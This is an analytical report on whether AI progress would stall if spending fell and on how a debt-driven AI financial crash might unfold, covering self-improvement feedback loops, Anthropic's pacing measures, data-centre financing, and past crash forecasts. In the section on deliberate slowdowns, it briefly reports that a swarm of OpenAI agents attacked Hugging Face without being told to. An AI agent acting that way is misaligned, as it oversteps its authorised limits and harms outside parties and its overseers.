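The common argument that AI can keep progressing without growth in spending depends on algorithms improving at the old rate even when laboratories have fewer new machines for experiments. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold, and at those rates the same budget buys ten times as much effective computing power every 1.6 years. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that algorithms would improve more slowly. In their model, if computing power grew only because hardware became cheaper, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen in the long run from seven months to roughly two and a half years.

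### Do better algorithms need more computing power?

Nobody has directly measured how quickly AI progress slows when spending does. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, review the evidence and find it thin. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models. The company presumably thought this large expense worthwhile, but that doesn't mean researchers with half as many chips would have found half as much. The one study that tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for chips was inconclusive.

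A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which they also discuss, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining ran at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements may therefore pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. If algorithms stand at 10 and compute at 8, capability is 64. Doubling the quality of the algorithms adds nothing, but raising compute to 10 lifts capability to 100. In such a world, progress would stop soon after computing power stopped growing, once algorithms had used up what the existing machines allowed.

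They also offer a more comforting explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected ever larger machines. If the machines stopped growing, researchers would look for ways to get more out of the machines they had, and might find plenty. Chinese developers under export controls are an obvious test case, but their results are hard to interpret because they have access to rivals' published ideas.

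Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better practice tasks. Filtering looks like a one-time gain. Companies can keep producing practice tasks, but that costs money too.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory give its teams different, randomly chosen amounts of computing power and staff, then compare what they discover. As a simpler substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the chips or twice the researchers. For now, the extreme case seems unlikely, because small models have improved too. But algorithmic progress probably does slow when growth in computing power slows, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, though perhaps by less.

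### AI as a researcher

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, progress might continue even when laboratories stop hiring and buying. The term for this is recursive self-improvement: better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop could speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1:

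1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled, so they put this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they call the hardest to measure.
3. The response of capability to better algorithms. They put this at 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain.

The loop sustains itself if each point the models gain increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A starting estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when measured productivity gains from AI were around zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

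Even 9% is probably too high, as they acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers thought the tools had sped them up.

The AI companies' own figures suggest a stronger effect. Anthropic has said that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code, according to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model's research decisions better than people's in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI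 reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

Most of these numbers measure activity. Eight times as much code does not necessarily mean eight times as many discoveries, particularly if code gets longer when it is easier to write. OpenAI did not disclose the starting level for the 100-fold rise. There is less outside evidence, but METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which is consistent with a feedback loop that is getting stronger.

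Below the 15% threshold, the loop only amplifies gains that come from staff and chips. At 9% a point, each gain in algorithms improves AI researchers enough to produce a further gain a little over half as large, which produces another in the same proportion, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is about 2.3 times as large. If growth in staff and chips halves, steady-state progress halves too, however much AI multiplies it.

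AI research offsets a spending slowdown only if its contribution per point rises while spending slows. In the same model, a rise from about 9% to about 12% would double the multiplier and cancel a halving of growth in the other inputs. That is not a big change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, but they don't say when it might reach 15%.

The gains may also be uneven. AI is best at research where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the training process very quickly until another part that it can't improve limits further progress. During a spurt, benchmark scores could rise sharply while abilities that are harder to test barely improve.

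AI systems that do research run on the same chips as a laboratory's experiments. A laboratory that loses half its computing power can run fewer of both, so after a deep enough cut, these systems would make up for less of the loss.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow progress while they have plenty of money. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

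In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to take more time to make each model safe, though he ruled out halting training. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to include countries such as China. He thought an extra "year or two" before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk.

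Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed the idea but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, a deliberate slowdown would affect released products but hardly change the pace of research inside the laboratories.

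Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Small-scale research continues, and the start will slip again if the work isn't finished.
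- The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research may use it at once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He wants a law that would extend the 14-day wait to between 60 and 90 days for every leading developer.

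A six-week delay sets progress back once without changing its rate. If a company's time horizon doubles every seven months, starting six weeks late leaves the horizon about 13% shorter at any given date than it would have been. The waiting period recurs with every generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule adds 12 weeks in total. The proposed law would add between a year and a year and a half, which is roughly the time Amodei asked for. His target therefore needs the law, because Anthropic's voluntary step provides only about a fifth of that time.

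Even these delays may overstate the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Outsiders also can't easily check the delays. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

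Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 in November. Investors, at least, did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

AI progress can recover faster after a voluntary pause than after a loss of funding, mainly because a laboratory that pauses keeps its chips, staff and paying customers. It also continues small experiments, so when training resumes it has better algorithms, and perhaps more machines, than when it stopped, and can quickly regain some of the lost progress. A laboratory that runs out of money loses its researchers and rented machines, and a later investor has to assemble both again. In an older example of lost funding, DARPA cancelled its speech programme and no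 large successor followed for eight years.

A company that chose to pause for a year while its rivals carried on might lose its customers and then its investors, though. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A legal limit on all developers would remove the danger from domestic rivals, but might worry investors in the whole industry.

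### What would have to fail together

A crash in chip purchases would not stop AI progress by itself. If purchases halved, installed compute would keep growing for years, and if they stopped, it would shrink by only about 15% a year. Laboratories could protect their training runs by cutting experiments, and better algorithms would still bring improvements. Capability would therefore go through a soft winter, though it would feel like a sharp slowdown to anyone used to the length of tasks AI can complete tripling every year.

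New records would stop within months only if three things happened at nearly all the leading companies at once. Training runs would have to shrink, or at least stop growing. Experiments would have to fall so far that better algorithms could no longer make up the difference. AI's own contribution to research would have to stay too small to replace the lost people and chips, which is more likely if the computing power it runs on is also shrinking. If many algorithms help only at larger scale, as in the extreme formula, a freeze in training compute could be enough to stop new records after a year or two.

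These inputs are linked because developers pay for all of them from the same budget. A company that has to cut rent, electricity and wages in the same quarter cuts training, experiments and AI researchers together. A government order to stop training could have the same effect without any financial trouble, but no government has issued one and Amodei does not want one.

A bust would leave cloud companies with idle machines, which they would have reason to rent out cheaply. Developers who still had money could then do more research per dollar, just as buyers of bankrupt railways and fibre networks could carry traffic for less. Progress would therefore halt abruptly only if almost every developer ran short of cash before cheap computing power could help the survivors. Whether that happens depends on how much developers have borrowed and how quickly their lenders and customers can withdraw.

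## What could turn a slowdown into a financial crash?

A company that builds data centres out of its own profits can get through a bad year by building fewer of them, but one that borrowed the money still owes interest, and its lenders may want to be repaid just when it has least cash. Debt could therefore turn disappointing sales into a crash, probably in steps. The borrowers most at risk are AI laboratories and neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power and often borrow to build it.

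| Step | What happens | What could stop the chain there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI company's revenue misses its plan | New investors cover the gap until sales catch up |
| 2 | Lenders charge more or lend less | A stronger company guarantees the debt, or existing loans have years to run |
| 3 | A debt-funded laboratory or neocloud cuts its orders | Another buyer takes the chips |
| 4 | Suppliers lose sales | The suppliers have large profits and other customers |
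| 5 | Chips and data centres lose value as collateral | Borrowers owe much less than the equipment is worth |
| 6 | Lenders tighten again, even for sound borrowers | The biggest buyers don't need to borrow, or central banks cut interest rates |

A chain of this kind began in early 2026 but went no further. OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business customers to Anthropic, according to the PitchBook research note *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026). But investors had just put $122 billion into the company, and its orders stayed in place. The neoclouds were less protected. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported that by late October their borrowing costs had soared and they might have to pull back.

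Trouble can also start with lenders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October that financing conditions could change abruptly for reasons such as worries about government debt, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). The brokerage JM Financial thinks something similar caused that autumn's fall in AI shares. It called the fall "not an earnings sell-off" because chip makers' profits were still growing while borrowing became more expensive and local opposition to data centres increased (NDTV Profit, 2026). A neocloud could rent out every chip it owns and still fail if it had to renew its loans at an interest rate that its rents didn't cover.

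### How falling collateral forces sales

Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth 100 and owes 70, and its loan agreement caps the debt at 70% of the chips' value. Chip prices then fall by 20%. The chips are worth 80, so the company may owe only 56. If it has no spare cash, it must sell chips to repay part of the loan, but selling 14 worth of chips isn't enough, because every sale also shrinks the collateral. The amount $S$ that it has to sell solves

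$$\frac{70 - S}{80 - S} = 0.7$$

which gives about 47, or 58% of the chips it owns. The table repeats the sum for other debts and other price falls.

| Fall in chip prices | Company owes 30 | Company owes 50 | Company owes 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Sells nothing | Sells nothing | Sells 26% of its chips |
| 20% | Sells nothing | Sells nothing | Sells 58% |
| 40% | Sells nothing | Sells 44% | Owes more than the chips are worth |

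Forced sales lower the price further and can push the next borrower over its limit. So a 20% fall in price that could be a nuisance in an industry that owes 30 could be a disaster in one that owes 70.

Some loans have no such limit and only require regular payments, and lenders often rely more on the borrower's rental contracts than on its machines. A fall in chip prices then hurts the borrower later, when it needs a new loan. Because chips lose value even in good years, a careful lender asks for repayment within a few years. If the debt shrinks faster than the chips lose value, the lender is fairly safe.

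### Who pays for the build-out

AI companies combine several kinds of finance, and a different party takes the first loss in each. Most of the examples below come from Ma, NDTV Profit and Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026).

| Source of money | Example from 2026 | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Microsoft, which still had cash left after its third-quarter spending | Shareholders |
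| New shares | Meta's plan to raise $95 billion | Shareholders |
| Bonds | Microsoft's sale of $25 billion | Shareholders, then bondholders |
| Private credit and other outside funds | Nvidia's platforms with BlackRock and five other institutions, which aim to raise more than $500 billion | The funds' investors |
| Leases | OpenAI's 20-year lease of a site in Ohio | The building's owner, then its lenders |
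| Suppliers | Nvidia's stakes in private companies, worth $47.9 billion | The supplier, which may lose a customer too |

Cash flow paid for most of the early boom but no longer covers the spending. The four hyperscalers spent $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 108% more than a year earlier, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies, summarised in The Tribune (2026). Capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. To keep building at this pace, these companies now have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, although the shortfall is not an accounting loss.

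Leases make the total debt harder to see. A tenant that signs a 20-year lease owes rent much as a borrower owes interest, while the landlord does the borrowing. Under American accounting rules, a lease normally goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the lease begins. A laboratory can therefore promise many billions in rent for buildings that don't exist yet and disclose this only in the notes to its accounts. If the laboratory is private, outsiders may not see the promise at all.

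### What Nvidia guaranteed in Ohio

The supplier deal that has drawn the most attention is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own the data centres, OpenAI will rent them, and they will run almost entirely on Nvidia's chips. The $105 billion often cited in press reports is the upper limit of Nvidia's guarantee on OpenAI's leases. Nvidia has not paid that sum and would not owe it merely because OpenAI missed a payment.

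*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the terms in Nvidia's regulatory filing. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy looks for another tenant or sells the building. Nvidia then generally pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers. If the minimum were 60 and a new tenant were worth 45 to SB Energy, Nvidia would pay 15. If a glut of data centres meant the building sold for only 20, Nvidia would pay 40. Nvidia can also take over the lease.

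OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payment it makes under the guarantee, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI had just defaulted. The guarantee can last 20 years, though it ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) is mostly right that Nvidia is backing the value of the property rather than OpenAI's rent. But NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* also describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments", and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* adds that the guarantee extends to power and transmission equipment.

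Nvidia says it made the deal because the leading laboratories are growing faster than their credit records can support. SB Energy still has to raise equity, and will then probably take out loans and perhaps sell bonds. Lenders should accept a lower interest rate with Nvidia's guarantee, which is meant to stop a bad year at OpenAI from causing a loan crisis for its landlord.

Critics call such deals circular because a supplier helps its customer pay for the supplier's own products. Nvidia denies this, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent. It has a point, since outside lenders should provide most of the construction money. But those lenders are partly relying on Nvidia. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips installed at the site. If demand for AI fell short everywhere, its sales would drop in the same months as the claims arrived. Nvidia replies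 that another tenant could easily use the site because so many companies use its chips. That is convincing if OpenAI fails alone, say by losing its customers to Anthropic, which would then need more computing power. But if every laboratory has more capacity than it can use, there may be no other tenant.

The deal can't cause a crash in 2027, because the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres open between 2028 and 2030. It also isn't enormous for Nvidia, whose latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion is larger than the whole cap. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) had reported a far bigger plan, with another $350 billion in chip financing. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on those reports, according to Fortune, so investors already disliked the idea of it lending its credit to customers.

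### How far orders depend on a few buyers

Four companies account for the $202 billion of quarterly spending. A fifth buyer, OpenAI, has promised its suppliers far more than it earns. Rolfes lists these obligations as of April 2026.

| Supplier | OpenAI's obligation, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | 350 |
| Oracle | 300 |
| Microsoft | 250 |
| Amazon | 138 |
| Nvidia | 100 |
| AMD | 90 |
| CoreWeave | 22 |

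Rolfes gives the total as $1.15 trillion, but these figures add up to $1.25 trillion. The smaller total probably predates a $100 billion extension of the Amazon contract. The Oracle contract alone requires OpenAI to pay $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion Rolfes expected it to earn that year after its partners' share. OpenAI's sales have since grown well beyond their April level, which should narrow the gap, though its costs have grown too.

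Rolfes argues that such commitments "do not flex downward" when revenue falls, but a supplier would usually rather accept a smaller order than bankrupt a customer in trouble. That protects OpenAI and moves the loss to the supplier, which may have borrowed on the basis of the full contract. Jason Wu of the IMF said in Bangkok in October that if people doubt AI can earn enough, shares lose value, debt becomes hard to service and promised revenue may not arrive, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

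The supplier figures also overlap. Oracle has to buy chips to serve OpenAI, so the same expected customer payments support both Oracle's contract and the chip maker's future sales. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI could buy, directly and indirectly, roughly $600 billion of its systems through 2030, for 16 gigawatts of computing capacity. Spread evenly over four years, that is $150 billion a year, almost a third of Nvidia's current annualized sales. The 12 gigawatts that OpenAI has already committed to or planned would come to about a quarter. Trouble at one laboratory would not ruin Nvidia, but few suppliers could lose a quarter of their sales without sharply cutting their own orders.

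JM Financial sees a parallel with the telecom bust, when equipment makers also financed weak customers. It expects trouble if outside investors stop funding the weaker AI companies, and it took OpenAI's smaller and cheaper funding round in November as the first sign. One round is weak evidence, and OpenAI did raise the money.

### Why debt makes a bust worse

*Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, examines share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. It counts a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose more than one standard deviation above their trend and then fell by over 15% within three years. It compares bubbles that came with rapid growth in lending to those that did not.

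Bubbles that grew alongside a credit boom raised the risk of a financial crisis and tended to be followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Many bubbles without a credit boom passed without serious harm. Housing bubbles fed by credit did the most damage, and stock bubbles without much credit did far less.

Losses on loans spread further than losses on shares, probably because shareholders have no contract to enforce. When a share loses 60% of its value, its owner is poorer, but the company owes nothing extra. When a loan goes bad, the lender has less money to lend to anyone, including borrowers outside the AI industry such as bakeries and hospitals.

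AI falls somewhere between the dangerous and the harmless cases in this study. Most of the value at stake is still in shares, but borrowing has grown quickly, and the IMF says AI-linked companies now account for a large part of both share and credit markets. The comparison calls for caution, because Jordà and colleagues measured lending across whole economies, and borrowing by one industry may not amount to a national credit boom. Countries with credit booms may also have other weaknesses that make their recessions worse. And the study measured bank loans, whereas AI companies often borrow through bonds and private funds, whose investors can't demand their money back overnight as depositors can. Banks lend to some of those funds, though, so losses could still reach them indirectly.

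A bust that involves little debt can still hurt the economy. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, expects households and businesses to spend less as their wealth falls, regardless of who owns the loans.

### What the IMF and OECD expect a crash to cost

The IMF modelled an AI correction in its October forecast, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did so in December. Neither treats it as the most likely outcome.

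| Scenario | Assumptions | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | Disappointing productivity or profits cause a sharp fall in AI investment and a steep fall in asset prices | World output 1.1% lower by 2028, American output 1.8% lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | High energy prices together with a sell-off in AI shares | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |

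The OECD figures, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026), add up to a loss of about 1.3% by 2028. That looks worse than the IMF's estimate, but part of it comes from energy prices, and the IMF treats an oil shock as a separate scenario. The IMF estimates that oil prices above $130 a barrel through early 2027 would take half a point off growth that year.

News reports give different figures for the IMF's estimates. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that a crash could cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 points. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) says that a decline in AI investment could reduce world output by 0.4% by 2028. Part of the difference may come from confusing growth in one year with the level of output, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* charts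 for its scenarios. The 0.4% may also describe a milder shock, since the IMF published two reports that week. The 1.1% figure has the clearest assumptions and is probably the safest to use.

A loss of 1.1% is modest for a crash. If the American loss of 1.8% were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, annual growth would fall from 2.3% to about 1.4%. Petya Koeva Brooks of the IMF told Reuters that even this scenario was unlikely to cause a global recession.

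These estimates could be too low. The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the AI boom will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so the 1.1% is only the extra loss from a crash compared with something like a soft winter. The fall from today's pace would be larger. Jefferies calculates that AI investment supplied 1.39 points of America's 2.1% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If that investment had stayed level, growth would have been about 0.7% even without a crash.

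That calculation exaggerates America's loss if it ignores imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Many of the machines come from Asia, and exporters there would bear part of the loss. South Korea's exports in September were over 80% higher than a year earlier. Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, said that world trade grew 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 and would have grown only 4.6% without AI goods.

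The other reason is that economic models generally represent a smooth rise in borrowing costs better than a series of bankruptcies that each cause the next. The chain in the first table is hard to model because it depends on who has guaranteed whom, and much of that information is private. An estimate that assumes lenders become cautious but not insolvent will miss the worst outcomes.

The IMF also mentioned events besides poor profits that might set off a collapse in confidence, such as complex AI programs getting out of control or devastating cyberattacks that use AI. Lenders could then withdraw even from AI companies with excellent sales.

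### Why the chain might break early

Optimists have a strong argument that the biggest buyers could withstand a slowdown. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, says the large cloud companies entered this cycle with plenty of cash. The market strategist Ed Yardeni expects them to keep their access to finance and go on spending. If they do, they could buy a failing neocloud's machines and Nvidia would still have its main customers, so the chain of failures would stop at the neoclouds.

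This argument is weaker than it was a year earlier, because three of the four now spend more than they bring in. They could certainly borrow for years, but their shareholders may not let them, so a company that can pay for a data centre may still decide not to build it. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% in one day in October after it reported heavier cash outflows and large spending plans. If several hyperscalers cut back to please their shareholders, suppliers would lose more sales than they would from any neocloud bankruptcy, even if no company defaulted.

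Optimists also point to the queue for chips and power, which protects suppliers when a single company fails. While both are scarce, a supplier can sell a laboratory's cancelled order to the next customer. This is probably the best explanation of why a missed target at OpenAI did so little harm. The queue gives much less protection against a general loss of confidence, since buyers may order more than they need when goods are scarce, and those extra orders disappear as soon as supply improves. Several customers in the queue may also be counting on revenue from the same laboratory.

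Yardeni thinks limits on money, electricity and local consent are healthy because they prevent companies from building too much at once. Ma cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. On those figures, investment growth would slow to about 25% in 2027 and investment would then stay flat, so even the optimistic forecast is a soft winter.

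Construction delays would be disappointing for a chip maker, but it could survive them. Whether a neocloud could depends on the terms of its loans, because interest may keep building up during the delay. A data centre that waits a year for a power connection earns nothing that year while the debt on it keeps growing. Delays make a glut less likely by spreading out spending, but they can also cause the missed revenue that starts the chain of events leading to a crash.

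A slowdown would also relieve some of the pressure on borrowers. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a slower build-out to reduce inflation and long-term interest rates, and Jefferies thinks a credit-driven slowdown could push the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, from raising rates towards cutting them. Lower rates would help sound companies refinance, but they take time to work, and with the IMF forecasting world inflation of 4.7% in 2026, central banks may hesitate to cut quickly. Lower rates are most likely to help a neocloud with full data centres and expensive loans, and can't do much for one whose customers have left.

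## What have forecasters predicted, and how have earlier warnings fared?

The IMF and the OECD regard an AI crash as possible but unlikely. Independent writers, traders and advisory firms have made bolder forecasts. Some expect AI to cool slowly, some expect a collapse, and others expect neither. Many of these forecasts have no date or probability, which makes them hard to check.

### Forecasts of a slow decline

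In June 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, suggested in *The Generative AI Fizzle™* that AI shares might sink gradually instead of collapsing. He argues that several companies now sell models of similar quality, so none can charge much more than the rest, price wars keep profits low, and investors slowly lose their enthusiasm. He expects people to keep using the models. He called the slow decline only a "maybe", gave no deadline, and admitted that one day's trading is weak evidence.

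Share prices have not followed that path so far. In a Reuters column, *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?*, McGeever (2026) dates the market's peak to early October, about three months after Marcus's post. By the end of November, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, was 45% below its own peak. Oracle's shares had crashed, losing 70% in a little over a year.

Fenollosa, who proposed the term "AI autumn" in August 2025, agreed that AI shares were overpriced but thought another winter "pretty much impossible". He argued that earlier winters came after failed promises had left researchers with mostly useless models, whereas today's models would be worth using for decades even if they never improved. That is a good reason to expect people to keep using AI, but a weaker reason to expect investors to keep funding it, since spending on Britain's railways fell 78%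 even though they were useful.

Some forecasters have implied a soft winter without using the term. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, lists a question on worldwide investment in AI companies beside an older one about an index of AI winters (Anthony, 2018). The figures for investment are $168 billion for 2023, $632 billion for 2025 and $1.94 trillion for 2032, all in 2021 dollars. On those figures, growth would drop from about 94% a year between 2023 and 2025 to about 17% a year between 2025 and 2032. However, only 74 people had contributed, and a crash in 2028 followed by a strong recovery would fit those three numbers.

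### Forecasts of a crash

The most carefully dated crash forecast is *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2024. Remmelt estimated at least an 80% chance that within five years AI investment would fall substantially and AI shares would crash, with both staying down for at least three months. He thought the industry could not keep investing over $600 billion a year for little revenue and no profit at the main laboratories.

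He then changed his estimate repeatedly, raising it to 90% in October and lowering it to 80% in November. In February 2025 he cut it to 40% because he had underestimated how quickly technology leaders would gain influence over the American government. By mid-March he was back at 70%, citing OpenAI's loss of about $5 billion in 2024, cheap competition from China's DeepSeek, Microsoft's cancelled data centres and the risk of a recession. A five-year forecast that moves by 50 points in four months probably rests on little firm evidence, though he deserves credit for publishing each change.

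He also never specified what counted as a "large" reduction in investment. The fall in shares in autumn 2026 may satisfy the share-price half of his forecast if it lasts three months. The investment half had not come true, since the four hyperscalers spent more than twice as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, doubts in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that a soft landing is possible. He claims that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron puts the total cost at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, although his inputs give $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centres and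 would have to provide between $500 billion and $1 trillion.

That total is the weakest part of his case, because developers can cancel plans. If they built half of the 190 gigawatts, the bill would halve, and suppliers could sell far less than they expected without anyone defaulting. His evidence from signed contracts is stronger. Anthropic had promised cloud and chip suppliers about $375 billion, and he says it must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to meet those commitments. He gives no probability of a collapse in that essay.

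### A bet that ended early

In May 2025 Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that at least two of three things had to happen:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $400 million.
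- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt thought he had roughly a one in four chance of winning the bet, so he expected to gain $2,500 on average. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4% and so expected to gain $3,800. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which turned his expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250.

Abramovitch had won the bet by early 2026. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and had probably passed $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic was also past its threshold for both years. By March, the result no longer depended on either company's future revenue, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

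Remmelt's lost bet is poor evidence against the crash he had in mind. He thought investors would withdraw while most customers kept paying, and he had wanted to measure investment, for example through venture capital deals. Abramovitch objected that interest rates or tariffs could move such figures without any AI crash, so they settled on revenue, which Remmelt had expected to hold up fairly well. His forecast for August 2029 is still open.

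### Forecasts that expect neither

William Eden predicted an AI winter on Twitter in early 2023. He thought AI systems were too unreliable and opaque, that hardware limits would stop them improving much, and that they would not earn enough. In reply, Grunewald gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, defined as a halving of annual global AI investment.

Grunewald answered each point. He wrote that AI looks unreliable because people judge it on tasks it can barely do. GPT-3 had correctly sorted lists of five single-digit numbers in only 10 of 50 attempts, but two years later ChatGPT correctly sorted lists of ten in all five of his trials. He thought that chips would keep improving and that companies were increasingly willing to spend. Answering a question with ChatGPT cost perhaps three to five times as much as a web search, and cheaper hardware alone would close that gap in three to six years.

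Each man was partly wrong. Eden doubted that the world's computing power would grow more than another hundredfold. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's newsletter, yearly additions of AI computing capacity in 2026 would be about 90 times those of 2022, and they were still accelerating past the point where he expected trouble. Grunewald expected ChatGPT and similar products to be profitable within one or two years, but OpenAI was still losing billions in 2024. Investors have accepted losses for longer than either man seems to have expected, as long as sales grew.

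Grunewald named three likely causes if a winter did come: larger models stop being much better, models keep failing on unfamiliar tasks, or good training data runs out. Toby Ord's argument that each step of progress is becoming more expensive is a version of the first. The International AI Safety Report 2026 and a 2026 OECD paper on AI trajectories to 2030 both include scenarios in which AI capabilities stall or improve more slowly, alongside faster ones.

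### What traders bet on

Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has run a question on an AI bust since November 2025. Under the rules of Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the answer is "yes" only if three of these six events occur within 90 days:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record.
- A large fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
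- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1.00 or less for five days in a row.
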